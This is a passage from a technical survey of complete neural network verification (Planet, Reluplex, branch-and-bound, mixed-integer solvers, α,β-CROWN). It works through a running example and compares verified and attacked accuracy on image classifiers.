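Reluplex also has a weaker relaxation. It keeps r ≥ 0 and r ≥ z but replaces the top edge of the triangle with r ≤ u. On the running example with b = 0.4, this gives a lower bound of −1.1, no better than the crude argument. In the network with two inputs it allows y to fall to −8, so it cannot prove the property without splitting. The triangle gives a lower bound of −4, which is enough for Planet to prove the property before the SAT solver starts. (Bunel and colleagues print this bound as −3, but that must be a slip, since x₁ = x₂ = 2 gives y = −4.)

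### Experiments

Ehlers tested Planet on collision avoidance and handwritten digits. The collision network predicts whether two vehicles will collide. It has six inputs, a layer of 40 units followed by max-pooling (which outputs the largest of several values), a layer of 19 units and two outputs. The 500 properties come from a binary search for the largest region around a training example in which the prediction stays the same, so some hold or fail by a very small margin.

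Ehlers compared Planet with Yices, a general SMT solver, and Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, but not with Reluplex, which appeared in the same year. Bunel and colleagues made that comparison in 2018, allowing two hours per property on a single processor core. Planet and Reluplex were both extremely fast on the collision properties. Reluplex settled 79.26% of 188 properties of the aircraft networks, while Planet found no counterexample to any of the false ones.

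Planet's lack of an early search for counterexamples could explain this result, but there are other possible explanations. Planet also has no rule for choosing which ReLU to split, whereas Reluplex gives priority to those it has repaired most often. Katz and colleagues had also used the same aircraft properties to develop Reluplex.

Planet is also weaker because it builds its triangles once and keeps them. Suppose the search on the running example fixes R1 as on, so that x is at least 0. The input of R3 then lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and a new triangle would have the top edge r ≤ 0.5x. With b = 0.4, the relaxed function becomes 0.4 − 0.5x. Its minimum is −0.1, which equals f*, and the point where it occurs, x = 1, is a real counterexample. With b = 0.7, the minimum is 0.2, which proves the property. With the old triangle, the lower bounds remain −0.35 for b = 0.4 and −0.05 for b = 0.7.

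Bunel and colleagues measured the effect with a verifier called reluBaB, which splits ReLUs as Planet does but recomputes the triangles after every split. On a sample of 20 aircraft properties, reluBaB averaged 1.69 seconds per subproblem, compared with 0.30 seconds for Reluplex and 0.0015 seconds for Planet. Although reluBaB was about a thousand times slower than Planet per subproblem, it significantly outperformed Planet on the aircraft properties as a whole. It also used a potentially faster linear programming solver, so recomputing the triangles may not explain the entire improvement.

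Recomputing everything becomes impractical in larger networks. In their 2020 tests on digit classifiers with more than a thousand ReLUs, Bunel and colleagues first tried properties that a mixed-integer solver could settle within 100 seconds. Planet, Reluplex and reluBaB timed out on every one.

### What later verifiers kept

Ehlers's lasting contribution to later verifiers is the triangle relaxation, which is used to compute lower bounds. Bunel and colleagues adopted it for their own branch-and-bound verifiers but got their upper bounds in other ways. De Palma and colleagues then replaced the general-purpose solver with algorithms that can solve several hundred of these relaxed problems at once on a graphics processor.

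Many current verifiers use a version of the triangle that takes less computation. They keep its top edge but replace the two lower edges with a single line, r ≥ αz, where α is any number from 0 to 1. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) describes this as a standard way to bound an unstable ReLU. To find counterexamples, OVAL and α,β-CROWN rely on gradient attacks instead of waiting for a complete assignment.

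The constraint-based approach continues in Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, and in NeuralSAT, which combines SAT-style search and conflict learning with more recent bounding methods. Shmuel and Katz extended Marabou with inequalities that involve several ReLUs at once, which can exclude combinations of values that separate triangles allow. Computing these inequalities for every ReLU takes a lot of computation, so they compute them for only a few, chosen by rules designed for deciding which ReLU to split. On fully connected digit classifiers, the extended version solved 49% more problems than standard Marabou and reduced running time by 17%.

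## Bunel et al.: upper and lower bounds inside branch-and-bound

A branch-and-bound verifier computes both a lower and an upper bound for every subproblem, so its search can end with a counterexample long before it has fixed the state of every ReLU. Planet has no upper bound until it finds a counterexample.

Branch-and-bound, a general method for minimising functions with many local minima, dates from 1960. Bunel and colleagues set out a version for neural networks in 2018 and extended it in 2020. In *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, Zhang, Fukuda and colleagues (2025) still call branch-and-bound the state of the art.

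### The algorithm

The search keeps a list of open subproblems, each stored with its lower bound. At the start, the list contains only the original problem and the incumbent is infinite. The search then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a subproblem and take it off the list.
2. Split it into parts (usually two) that together cover it.
3. Compute an upper bound and a lower bound for each part.
4. If an upper bound is below the incumbent, make it the new incumbent. Discard every subproblem on the list whose lower bound is not below the new incumbent.
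5. Add each part to the list if its lower bound is below the incumbent, and discard it otherwise.
6. Set the global lower bound to the smallest lower bound on the list. Stop if the incumbent exceeds it by no more than a chosen tolerance, and otherwise return to step 1.

Discarding a part is safe because no input in it can have a lower value than the incumbent. Any input with a lower value must therefore lie in one of the open subproblems, so the global lower bound is valid. If the list of open subproblems becomes empty, no such input exists and the incumbent equals f*.

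This outline leaves open which subproblem to pick, how to split it and how to compute the bounds. Bunel and colleagues always pick the subproblem with the lowest lower bound. That subproblem determines the global lower bound, so splitting any other one cannot raise it. (Other orders can be better for finding counterexamples.)

### The search on the running example

The relaxation over the whole interval has its minimum at x = 0, and running the network there gives the first upper bound. Neither value of b is settled yet, so the search splits R3, which computes ReLU(x − 0.5).

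| Subproblem | Lower bound, b = 0.4 | Upper bound, b = 0.4 | Lower bound, b = 0.7 | Upper bound, b = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole interval | −0.35 | 0.4 | −0.05 | 0.7 |
| R3 off (x ≤ 0.5) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| R3 on (x ≥ 0.5) | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With R3 off, f is b + |x|, which is lowest at x = 0. With R3 on, f is b + 1.5 − 2x, which is lowest at x = 1. The relaxation gives both minima exactly, so the upper and lower bounds agree in each part.

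For b = 0.4, the linear program for the "on" part returns x = 1. The network outputs −0.1 there, so x = 1 is a real counterexample. For b = 0.7, the same input lowers the incumbent from 0.7 to 0.2. No open subproblem has a lower bound below 0.2, so the minimum is 0.2 and the property holds.

A good incumbent can save more work in a harder example. Suppose a looser relaxation had given the "off" part a lower bound of 0.3 when b = 0.7. If the search had already tried x = 1, its incumbent would be 0.2 and it could discard that part. If it had tried only x = 0, its incumbent would be 0.7 and it would need to split the part again.

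### When only the sign matters

Verification requires only the sign of f*, so Bunel and colleagues simplify the algorithm by starting the incumbent at 0 instead of infinity. The search then discards any part whose lower bound is at or above 0. It ends as soon as it finds an input with a negative value or the list is empty. An empty list proves the property.

The starting value of 0 is a cut-off and need not be an upper bound on f*. When the property holds with a positive margin, 0 is below every value that f takes.

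The yes/no version can finish much earlier. With b = 0.8, the relaxation of the whole interval gives a lower bound of 0.05, which already proves the property. Finding the exact minimum would still require the split on R3, because the upper bound is 0.8. The yes/no version can also need more work when f* is very close to 0, because the exact version may reach its tolerance and stop before determining the sign of f*.

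Upper bounds don't speed up a yes/no proof. If the property holds, f is never negative, so no input can lower the cut-off. The verifier would open the same subproblems without computing upper bounds, assuming it doesn't use them to choose its splits. In the example with a lower bound of 0.3, it could discard the "off" part whether or not it had tried x = 1.

If the property fails, the cut-off stays at 0 until the search finds a counterexample and ends. Upper bounds therefore never prune anything in the yes/no version. They can only end the search early, but this can save a great deal of time because the search would otherwise keep splitting until some subproblem becomes exact.

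When only the sign matters, a verifier can also replace the lower bound with a test of whether the relaxation allows f ≤ 0, and discard the part if it does not. Planet and Reluplex both use such tests. However, a yes/no test gives no number for ranking the open subproblems.

### Where the upper bounds come from

Bunel and colleagues first obtained upper bounds by evaluating the network at random points in each subproblem. Splitting makes this more effective because it concentrates the samples. In the running example with b = 0.4, the chance that a random point is a counterexample is one in forty over the whole interval, but one in ten within the "on" part. Sampling is easy when every subproblem is a box, but harder when a subproblem consists of the inputs that put certain ReLUs in certain states, since those inputs can form a shape that is awkward to sample from.

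BaBSR, the 2020 version for larger networks, instead runs the network at the solution of the linear program. The verifier already solves this program to get the lower bound, so the upper bound takes only one extra forward pass. The solution is also a sensible point to try because the relaxed network's output is lowest there. This solution is often spurious near the top of the tree, as x = 0 is in the example, but becomes more reliable as the search fixes more ReLUs and the relaxation tightens.

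When the split is on a ReLU in a deeper layer, an input may put that ReLU in the required state in the relaxation but not in the real network. The input then belongs to a different subproblem, and the network's output at that input is not necessarily an upper bound for the current one. It is still an upper bound on f*, so it can be used as the incumbent.

Bunel and colleagues found that solving the linear programs was the main bottleneck in their approach. De Palma and colleagues therefore built BaDNB (Branch and Dual Network Bound) around a solver that can run on a graphics processor and stop before it reaches the exact minimum.

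The solver splits the linear program by layer. The program requires the values leaving one layer to equal the values entering the next. The solver gives each layer its own copy of these shared values and lets the copies differ. For each pair of copies, it adds a term ρ(z_B − z_A) to the objective, where z_A is the earlier layer's copy, z_B is the later layer's copy and ρ is a multiplier. For fixed multipliers, the solver can easily minimise over each layer separately. Any choice of multipliers gives a valid lower bound, and the solver repeatedly adjusts the multipliers to raise the bound.

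In the running example, each of the three ReLUs has one multiplier. With b = 0.4 and all multipliers at 0, each ReLU takes its own worst value, and the lower bound is −1.1, the same as the crude bound. Multipliers of −0.75, 0 and 0.75 raise the lower bound to −0.35, the exact minimum of the linear program.

BaDNB gets an upper bound by running the network at the last input the solver used. With the simpler of De Palma and colleagues' two solvers, this input minimises a linear function over the box, so it is a corner, with each pixel at one end of its range. An FGSM step from the centre of the box also lands on a corner, but it takes its signs from the network's gradient instead of the relaxation. The other solver, which did better in most of their tests, gives a weighted average of corners.

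The solver usually stops early, so this input may not minimise the relaxation, but evaluating the network on it still gives a valid upper bound. A loose lower bound can also come with a useful input. With multipliers of 0, 0 and 0.75, the lower bound in the example is only −1.1, but the input is x = 1, which is a counterexample. BaDNB would therefore find it without any split, whereas the exact solution of the linear program is x = 0, which is spurious.

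BaDNB also tries many inputs at once. It takes the 100 to 1,600 subproblems with the lowest lower bounds (the number depends on the experiment), splits each in two, and computes bounds for all the new parts together.

A linear program's solution can also serve as the starting point for an attack. In *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, Henriksen and Lomuscio (2020) describe VeriNet, a verifier that looks for counterexamples by running gradient descent on the real network, starting from the relaxation's spurious solutions.

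This would not help at the top of the tree in the running example, because x = 0 is a local minimum but not a counterexample. It would help if the relaxation returned x = 0.9, where the network outputs 0.1 when b = 0.4. That point is not a counterexample, but descent from it reaches x = 1, which is one. OVAL similarly starts some of its MI-FGSM runs from inputs derived from the relaxation.

### Splitting inputs or ReLUs

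A verifier can also split the range of an input. The simplest rule that Bunel and colleagues test, which they call BaB, cuts the widest input range in half. In the running example, this produces the intervals from −1 to 0 and from 0 to 1. Recomputing the triangles then gives the same bounds as the split on R3, so one split settles both values of b.

Splitting an input has some practical advantages. It changes only the limits of a box, and smaller input ranges can tighten the limits on ReLUs in every layer. It also never creates an empty subproblem, whereas splitting ReLUs can. In the example, R1 is off only if x ≤ 0 and R3 is on only if x ≥ 0.5, so no input satisfies both. The verifier has to detect such contradictions.

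Which input is split can matter a lot. BaBSB, a more careful version of BaB, tries a split on every input and computes a quick lower bound for both halves, using a method by Wong and Kolter. It then splits the input for which the lower of the two bounds is highest. This works well for the aircraft networks, which have only five inputs. An image with 784 pixels requires at least 784 comparisons for every split, and each split leaves 783 ranges unchanged. Halving every range once would produce 2^784 boxes.

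ReLU splitting avoids this growth with the number of pixels, but a network may have thousands of unstable ReLUs to choose from. BaBSR scores each one by estimating how much fixing it would change the lower bound. It ignores most indirect effects on other ReLUs, so it can compute all the scores in a single backward pass. In the running example, BaBSR correctly chooses R3, which scores 0.75. R1 and R2 score 0 because the relaxation already represents them exactly when minimising f.

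The scores are less reliable when many ReLUs in a layer respond similarly to the input, because fixing one then restricts the others, and the scores do not account for this. BaBSR also avoids splitting in the sparsest convolutional layer until the other scores are small, because Bunel and colleagues found that such splits often raised the lower bound only slightly.

De Palma and colleagues combine the two approaches in filtered smart branching. The verifier uses quick scores to select up to two candidate ReLUs in each layer. It then computes actual lower bounds for both states of every candidate and picks the candidate whose worse state has the highest bound.

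All these rules are designed to raise lower bounds. They can speed up the search for a counterexample by discarding parts that contain none, but they do not direct the search to the part where a counterexample is most likely.

### Results on small networks

Bunel and colleagues found that BaBSB settled 185 of the 188 aircraft properties (98.40%) within one hour, while Reluplex settled 149 (79.26%) in two hours. BaBSB reached 149 in about a hundredth of the time Reluplex took.

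Much of the improvement comes from choosing carefully which input to split. BaBSB and BaB differ only in this choice, and on a sample of 20 properties BaBSB needed about a tenth as many subproblems. It averaged 1.81 seconds per subproblem, against 2.11 for BaB. Whether the method splits inputs or ReLUs had much less effect, since BaB performed similarly to reluBaB, which splits ReLUs in a fixed order. The rest of the improvement came from recomputing the triangles.

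These figures combine violated and proved properties, so they do not show how much the upper bounds contributed. All three methods used random samples for upper bounds, and the comparison between them mainly tests the splitting rule.

Bunel and colleagues also studied how the margin affects difficulty, using 27 variations on a small network. In some of these, they changed only the margin by which the property held or failed, much as changing b does in the running example. Properties with a large margin in either direction were easy to settle, while those with a small margin took significantly longer. The algorithm would lead us to expect this, because a large positive margin lets the verifier discard subproblems even with loose lower bounds, and a large negative margin usually makes counterexamples easier to find. But Bunel and colleagues point out that 27 networks are a small sample.

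Every property in Bunel and colleagues' TwinStream benchmark holds, so upper bounds could not have ended any search early. The team built the benchmark's networks so that the neurons within a layer are strongly correlated. BaB and BaBSB, which split the input domain, performed worst, even though the networks have only 5 to 25 inputs. A general mixed-integer solver did best, using bounds on each ReLU from Planet's relaxation.

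Among the methods that split ReLUs, BaBSR and reluBaB did poorly. BaBSR's scores were misleading because of the correlations, and reluBaB took too long to recompute limits. A compromise, which used BaBSR's scores but accurately recomputed one layer's limits after each split, did better than both. So input splitting is not always the better choice when a network has few inputs.

### Results on image classifiers

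Bunel and colleagues tested BaBSR on two convolutional networks that classify handwritten digits, one with 4,804 ReLUs and a reduced version with 1,226. They tried 1,000 properties on the larger network and 1,200 on the smaller, with a limit of one hour per property.

BaBSB solved some of the easy properties but did much worse than the mixed-integer solver. BaBSR beat that solver across the whole range of properties on the larger network. On the smaller network, it did much better on easy properties but slightly worse on the hardest. Bunel and colleagues suspect that BaBSR's scores become unreliable after many splits. Each linear program took 0.17 seconds on the smaller network, or about 21,000 an hour, and more than 2 seconds on the larger, or fewer than 1,800 an hour. The search on the larger network may have ended before the scores became unreliable.

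BaBSR also did far better than Planet and Reluplex, although all three split ReLUs. Bunel and colleagues attribute this to BaBSR's scores and to stopping early when it finds a counterexample. They did not test the two features separately, and early stopping could have helped only on the violated properties.

De Palma and colleagues compared verifiers on three networks trained on CIFAR-10: Base (3,172 ReLUs), Wide (6,244) and Deep (6,756). Each network has 100 properties, each of which concerns a single rival class. The allowed pixel change varies by property and was chosen to make the problem neither trivial nor intractable for BaBSR. The table gives the share of properties still unsettled after an hour and the average time, counting each unsettled property as a full hour.

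| Verifier | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer solver | 2,582 s, 57% | 1,703 s, 38% | 1,831 s, 25% |
| BaBSR with a standard linear programming solver | 1,352 s, 25% | 1,237 s, 17% | 783 s, 7% |
| BaBSR with De Palma and colleagues' solver | 809 s, 20% | 499 s, 10% | 207 s, 3% |
| BaDNB | 309 s, 7% | 166 s, 4% | 10.5 s, 0% |

The first two verifiers ran on six processor cores and BaDNB ran on a graphics processor, so the differences in time reflect hardware as well as algorithms. On Base, BaDNB examined about 38,500 subproblems on average, against 7,000 for standard BaBSR. Dividing average time by average number of subproblems gives about 0.008 seconds per subproblem for BaDNB and 0.19 seconds for BaBSR.

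Faster bounds are not always better, though. De Palma and colleagues also tried BaBSR with lower bounds that each need only one backward pass. On Base, this version examined more than 700,000 subproblems per property on average and still left 66% of the properties unsettled, because the bounds were too loose to discard enough subproblems.

Better splitting made the largest difference on Deep. With the same solver, filtered smart branching cut the average time on Deep from 234 to 32 seconds and the average number of subproblems from about 15,400 to 1,700. On Base, it cut the time by about a third. Accurate limits on individual ReLUs mattered less. Computing them only once, at the start, raised the number of subproblems on Base from about 57,000 to 97,000 but reduced the time from 385 to 329 seconds.

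None of these experiments separates violated properties from proved ones or changes only the method for upper bounds. They are good evidence for faster lower bounds and better splits, but they do not show whether BaDNB's way of choosing inputs finds counterexamples sooner than BaBSR's.

The same is true of the tests on two larger CIFAR-10 networks, which required the correct class to beat all nine rivals. BaDNB left 4 of 82 properties unsettled on a network with 16,643 ReLUs, and 8 of 56 on one with 49,411. BaBSR with the standard solver left 21 and 20 unsettled, respectively. On the smaller network, BaBSR examined an average of only 32 subproblems per property, so it had little opportunity to benefit from branching.

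VeriNet left 19 properties unsettled on each network. De Palma and colleagues took its results from the 2020 verification competition, where it ran on an eight-core processor with a time limit of five minutes instead of an hour. The comparison therefore cannot show whether descending from the relaxation's solution is better than just running the network on that solution.

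## Tjeng et al.: exact solvers and the gap between attacked and verified accuracy

The mixed-integer solver that Bunel and colleagues used as a baseline is a general-purpose optimiser. It minimises a linear function under linear constraints, and some of the variables must be whole numbers. Anyone who can write a network in that form can use the solver's branch-and-bound, with its upper and lower bounds, without programming it themselves.

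Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, made this formulation efficient enough to run on whole test sets. On some networks, the solver either proved robustness or found a counterexample for every image. This gave the true robust accuracy and showed how far off the bounds from earlier attacks and proofs had been.

### One 0/1 variable per ReLU

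Take an unstable ReLU with input z between l and u, and output r. Tjeng and colleagues add a variable a, which is 1 if the ReLU is on and 0 if it is off, and impose four inequalities:

r ≥ 0

r ≥ z

r ≤ u · a

r ≤ z − l(1 − a)

If a = 0, the inequality r ≤ u · a becomes r ≤ 0, so r must be 0. Then r ≥ z requires z ≤ 0, as it should for a ReLU that is off. The last inequality becomes r ≤ z − l, which always holds because r is 0 and z is never below l.

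If a = 1, the last inequality becomes r ≤ z. Together with r ≥ z, this forces r = z, and r ≥ 0 then requires z ≥ 0. The inequality r ≤ u · a becomes r ≤ u, which excludes nothing.

If a can also take fractional values, the four inequalities describe Ehlers's triangle. In the running example with b = 0.4, the spurious solution at x = 0 has a = 0.5 for R3, so the relaxation treats that ReLU as half on.

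The limits l and u affect how loose the relaxation is. Several earlier encodings replaced them with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u. For R3, M is 1.5, and the relaxed minimum drops from −0.35 to −1.6. When Tjeng and colleagues made this replacement on a digit classifier, the average time per image rose from 3.52 to 4,598 seconds.

Computing the limits also takes time, so Tjeng and colleagues start with interval arithmetic and solve linear programs only for the ReLUs that it cannot show to be stable. A stable ReLU needs no 0/1 variable, since its output is either always 0 or always equal to its input. Beginning with interval arithmetic took less than half as long as using linear programs from the start.

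### Feasible points and proved bounds

All three ReLUs in the running example are unstable, so there are three variables and eight on/off patterns. Three of these contain an interval of inputs:

- R2 on, the others off: x from −1 to 0
- R1 on, the others off: x from 0 to 0.5
- R1 and R3 on, R2 off: x from 0.5 to 1

In two more patterns, R3 is off and R1 and R2 are either both on or both off. These hold only at x = 0, where the encoding allows either state. The other three are impossible, because R3 can be on only if x is at least 0.5, and then R1 must be on and R2 off.

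The solver doesn't need to try all eight. With b = 0.4, it can split on R3's variable, just as the branch-and-bound search split R3. Suppose it begins with a = 0 and finds x = 0, with value 0.4. This point is feasible, meaning it satisfies every constraint, including the whole-number condition. It therefore describes a real run of the network, so 0.4 is an upper bound on f*.

The solver has not yet examined the branch with a = 1, so its only lower bound there is −0.35, from the relaxation of the whole interval. If the solver stopped now, it would return the feasible point with value 0.4 and a proved lower bound of −0.35. If it continues, it finds x = 1 in the a = 1 branch, and the upper and lower bounds both become −0.1.

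Tjeng and colleagues stress that, contrary to an earlier paper's claim, the proved bound is valid no matter when the solver stops. They make this point about bounds on individual neurons, but it also applies to the bound on f*.

### From one image to a test set

Attacked accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which an attack finds no counterexample. Verified accuracy counts only the images proved to have no counterexample. True robust accuracy lies between the two.

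Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly. An attack finds counterexamples for 250 of these, so attacked accuracy is 65%. A verifier proves 600 of the remaining 650 robust, so verified accuracy is 60%. The other 50 images are undecided, so true robust accuracy lies between 60% and 65%.

Suppose the verifier runs for longer, proves another 25 images robust and finds counterexamples for 10 that the attack missed. The range narrows to between 62.5% and 64%, with 15 images undecided. If a paper reported the original attacked accuracy next to the final verified accuracy, the difference would be 2.5 percentage points, although only 1.5% of the images were undecided. The difference equals the undecided share only if attacked accuracy also counts the verifier's counterexamples.

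### The solver against PGD

Tjeng and colleagues tested eleven combinations of network and radius on two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. They ran the solver on eight processor cores, with a limit of 1,200 seconds per image. On MNIST, a radius of 0.1 means a tenth of the range from black to white.

The table covers seven of the eleven. Its accuracies are 100% minus the error rates that Tjeng and colleagues give. "Relaxation" training minimised an upper bound on the worst-case loss, computed from a linear relaxation. "Semidefinite" training used a different relaxation, and "adversarial" training used PGD.

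| Network, training and radius | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy after the solver's counterexamples | Verified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small convolutional, relaxation, 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 95.62% | 0% |
| Digits, small convolutional, adversarial, 0.1 | 95.90% | 95.79% | 92.79% | 3.00% |
| Digits, one hidden layer, semidefinite, 0.1 | 88.49% | 85.64% | 69.19% | 16.45% |
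| Digits, large convolutional, relaxation, 0.3 | 80.30% | 75.88% | 75.81% | 0.07% |
| Digits, small convolutional, relaxation, 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 51.02% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, relaxation, 2/255 | 51.77% | 50.16% | 49.80% | 0.36% |
| CIFAR-10, residual, relaxation, 8/255 | 23.48% | 22.71% | 22.40% | 0.31% |

The solver found a counterexample for every image on which PGD had found one, and for some that PGD missed. On the small relaxation-trained network at radius 0.1, PGD missed counterexamples for 27 of the 10,000 test images. At radius 0.4, it missed them for 976 images, about 43% of the correctly classified images that had counterexamples.

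Tjeng and colleagues measured the distance from each image to its nearest counterexample and found that PGD did worst when this distance was close to the radius. Their explanation is that few starting points then lead to a counterexample. The running example with b = 0.4 is a case of this, since the nearest counterexample to the centre of the interval is 0.95 away and the radius is 1. They warn that someone could exploit this by training a network to have many counterexamples close to the edge of the box, so that it looked robust under PGD. (Their analysis gave PGD a single random start per image, and restarts would have found some of the missing counterexamples.)

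### Why the solver finished on some networks

The two small convolutional networks at radius 0.1 have identical architectures, with 4,804 ReLUs each. The solver averaged 3.5 seconds per image on the relaxation-trained network and 136 seconds on the adversarially trained one. An average of 121 ReLUs were unstable in the relaxation-trained network, compared with 546 in the adversarially trained one. On the relaxation-trained network, the solver settled more than 95% of images without splitting on any variable.

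Training on a relaxation probably makes more ReLUs stable because the relaxation is exact for stable ReLUs and loose for unstable ones. The training loss is an upper bound that grows with the looseness, so making more ReLUs stable is one way to reduce it. The effect was specific to the training radius. In the network trained at 0.1, the number of unstable ReLUs rose sharply once the radius passed 0.102.

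Tjeng and colleagues found that solve time depends on both the number of unstable ReLUs and how many rival classes the solver can rule out in advance. It can rule out a class whose highest possible score is below another class's lowest possible score. The large convolutional network trained at radius 0.1 had 312 unstable ReLUs and took 46 seconds per image, while the semidefinite network had 298 and took 312 seconds. The solver ruled out almost seven of the nine rivals on the large network and none on the semidefinite one.

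Changing a network after training can also make it easier to verify. Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of the semidefinite network's first-layer weights and a quarter of its second-layer weights to 0, and rescaled the rest. Ordinary test error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%, but the share of undecided images fell from 16.45% to 3.23%, and verified accuracy rose from 69.19% to 81.74%.

### Networks trained to be verifiable

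Most recent training methods combine an attack with a relaxation. De Palma and colleagues (2023) studied losses that range between two extremes. One extreme is the loss at an input found by an attack, and the other is an upper bound on the worst-case loss from interval arithmetic. The simplest combination is a weighted average:

(1 − w) · attack loss + w · interval loss

Raising w from near 0 to near 1 makes the network easier to verify but less accurate. The combined loss need not bound anything, and De Palma and colleagues found that values of w that brought it closer to the worst-case loss did not necessarily train better networks.

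At that time, attacked accuracy on ImageNet had reached 57.70% at radius 4/255, while the best verified accuracy was 9.54% at radius 1/255, on downscaled images. The figures come from different networks, so they are not upper and lower bounds on one network's robust accuracy.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, report attacked and verified accuracy for the same networks. They train a teacher network adversarially, then train a student to match the teacher's class probabilities on attacked images, with an added interval loss. They attack each correctly classified image with AutoAttack and, if the attack fails, try to verify the image with α,β-CROWN, allowing at most 1,000 seconds per image. TinyImageNet, in the last row of the table, is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

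| Test set and radius | Ordinary accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Verified accuracy | Difference between attacked and verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% | 0.02 points |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% | 0.66 points |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% | 3.31 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% | 0.85 points |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% | 2.95 points |

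On CIFAR-10, the difference is larger at the smaller radius. This may be partly because Melis and colleagues used a w of 0.01 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. When they lowered w on TinyImageNet, ordinary and attacked accuracy rose, while verified accuracy rose at first and then fell steeply.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark based on six networks trained with the weighted average above. α,β-CROWN ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 properties and left 2,994 (4.99%) undecided. The undecided images were counted directly rather than inferred from a separate attack.

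The worst case was a wide CIFAR-10 network at radius 2/255, which had a verified accuracy of 60.28%, with 14.33% of images undecided. A narrower network had a verified accuracy of 66.04%, with 6.58% undecided. True robust accuracy is between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wide network and between 66.04% and 72.62% for the narrow one. Because these ranges overlap, either network could be more robust, even though the narrow one has the higher verified accuracy.

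Melis and colleagues' comparison with an earlier training method, CC-DIST, has the same problem. With the same teacher and verifier on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CC-DIST had higher attacked accuracy than their method (69.97% against 68.38%) but lower verified accuracy (59.80% against 65.20%). A ranking by verified accuracy partly reflects how easy each network is to verify.

Researchers who use only a fast incomplete verifier can still report both verified and attacked accuracy. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) give attacked accuracy as an upper limit on what a complete verifier could prove.

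### Weak attacks or weak proofs?

An undecided image either has a counterexample that the attack missed or is robust but lacks a proof. The best evidence on which is more common comes from the five of Tjeng et al.'s eleven cases in which their solver settled every image. Comparing the solver's results with PGD and with the best earlier proofs divides the original gap into two parts, one for each kind of image, given here in percentage points.

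| Digit classifier and radius | Gap between PGD and earlier proofs | Due to missed counterexamples | Due to missing proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, relaxation, 0.1 | 1.71 | 0.27 | 1.44 |
| Two hidden layers, adversarial, 0.1 | 6.38 | 0.71 | 5.67 |
| Small convolutional, relaxation, 0.2 | 7.96 | 1.14 | 6.82 |
| Small convolutional, relaxation, 0.3 | 12.33 | 3.09 | 9.24 |
| Small convolutional, relaxation, 0.4 | 23.27 | 9.76 | 13.51 |

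Missing proofs account for most of the gap in every case, though for the small convolutional network their share falls from about 84% to 58% as the radius grows from 0.1 to 0.4. Tjeng and colleagues also ran a slower solver, GLPK, on that network at radius 0.1. It left 3.80% of images undecided, and the faster solver's results imply that about three quarters of those images were robust.

These are small networks, and both attacks and proofs have since improved. They are also the networks on which an exact solver could finish, so they may not be typical.

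The evidence for larger networks is less direct, but it also suggests that the gap comes mainly from failed proofs. Melis and colleagues' adversarially trained teacher for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 had an attacked accuracy of 72.41%, but α,β-CROWN verified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Ten images are too few to estimate verified accuracy precisely. However, the student had a gap of only 3.31 points with the same architecture, attack and verifier. For weak attacks to be the main cause of the teacher's gap, AutoAttack would have to miss counterexamples on a large share of the teacher's images.

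This reasoning is less reliable for the few per cent of images that remain undecided after a strong attack and a long proof attempt. Bunel and colleagues found that properties with a small margin take longest to settle, and Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD fails most often when the nearest counterexample is close to the edge of the box. Images near the boundary between robust and non-robust are therefore hard for both the verifier and the attack, and hidden counterexamples may be more common among them than the table suggests. Running the verifier for longer could settle some of these images either way, as could a search designed for them, such as BaB-Attack.

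## Xu et al. and α,β-CROWN: attacks combined with fast lower bounds

Solving linear programs was the slowest part of Bunel and colleagues' verifier, and general-purpose solvers are hard to run in parallel on a graphics processor. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) replaced most of these programs with bound propagation, which computes lower bounds much faster. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) then added multipliers that let bound propagation fully account for splits.

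The verifier α,β-CROWN, which Ladner and colleagues list in first place for 2026, builds on both methods and adds gradient attacks, which neither paper's algorithm includes. The two methods help find counterexamples by discarding parts of the search faster and, in Wang and colleagues' version, by providing inputs to try.

### Bound propagation

Bound propagation reduces the whole network to one linear function that never exceeds f. It works backwards from the output:

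1. Write f as a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLU outputs, plus a constant.
2. Enclose each unstable ReLU between two lines. The upper line is the top edge of Ehlers's triangle, and the lower line is r = αz, where the slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. Use the lower line if the ReLU's weight is positive and the upper line if it is negative.
3. The expression is now linear in the inputs to that layer's ReLUs. Rewrite each of these inputs as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and repeat until only the network's input x remains.

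The result has the form f(x) ≥ a · x + c. Over a box with centre x₀ and radius ε, the right-hand side is lowest when each pixel sits at one end of its range, which gives the lower bound

a · x₀ + c − ε‖a‖₁

The same procedure gives the limits l and u on each ReLU's input, with that input in place of f. The procedure is mostly matrix multiplication, much like running the network forwards or backwards, so it suits a graphics processor. Xu and colleagues report in a poster that it is about 100 times as fast as a linear-program verifier. When a simple rule sets the slopes, the procedure is called CROWN.

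### Adjusting the slopes

In the running example with b = 0.4, the first two ReLUs have positive weights and R3 has a negative one. Bound propagation gives

f(x) ≥ 0.4 + α₁x − α₂x − 0.75(x + 1) = −0.35 + (α₁ − α₂ − 0.75)x

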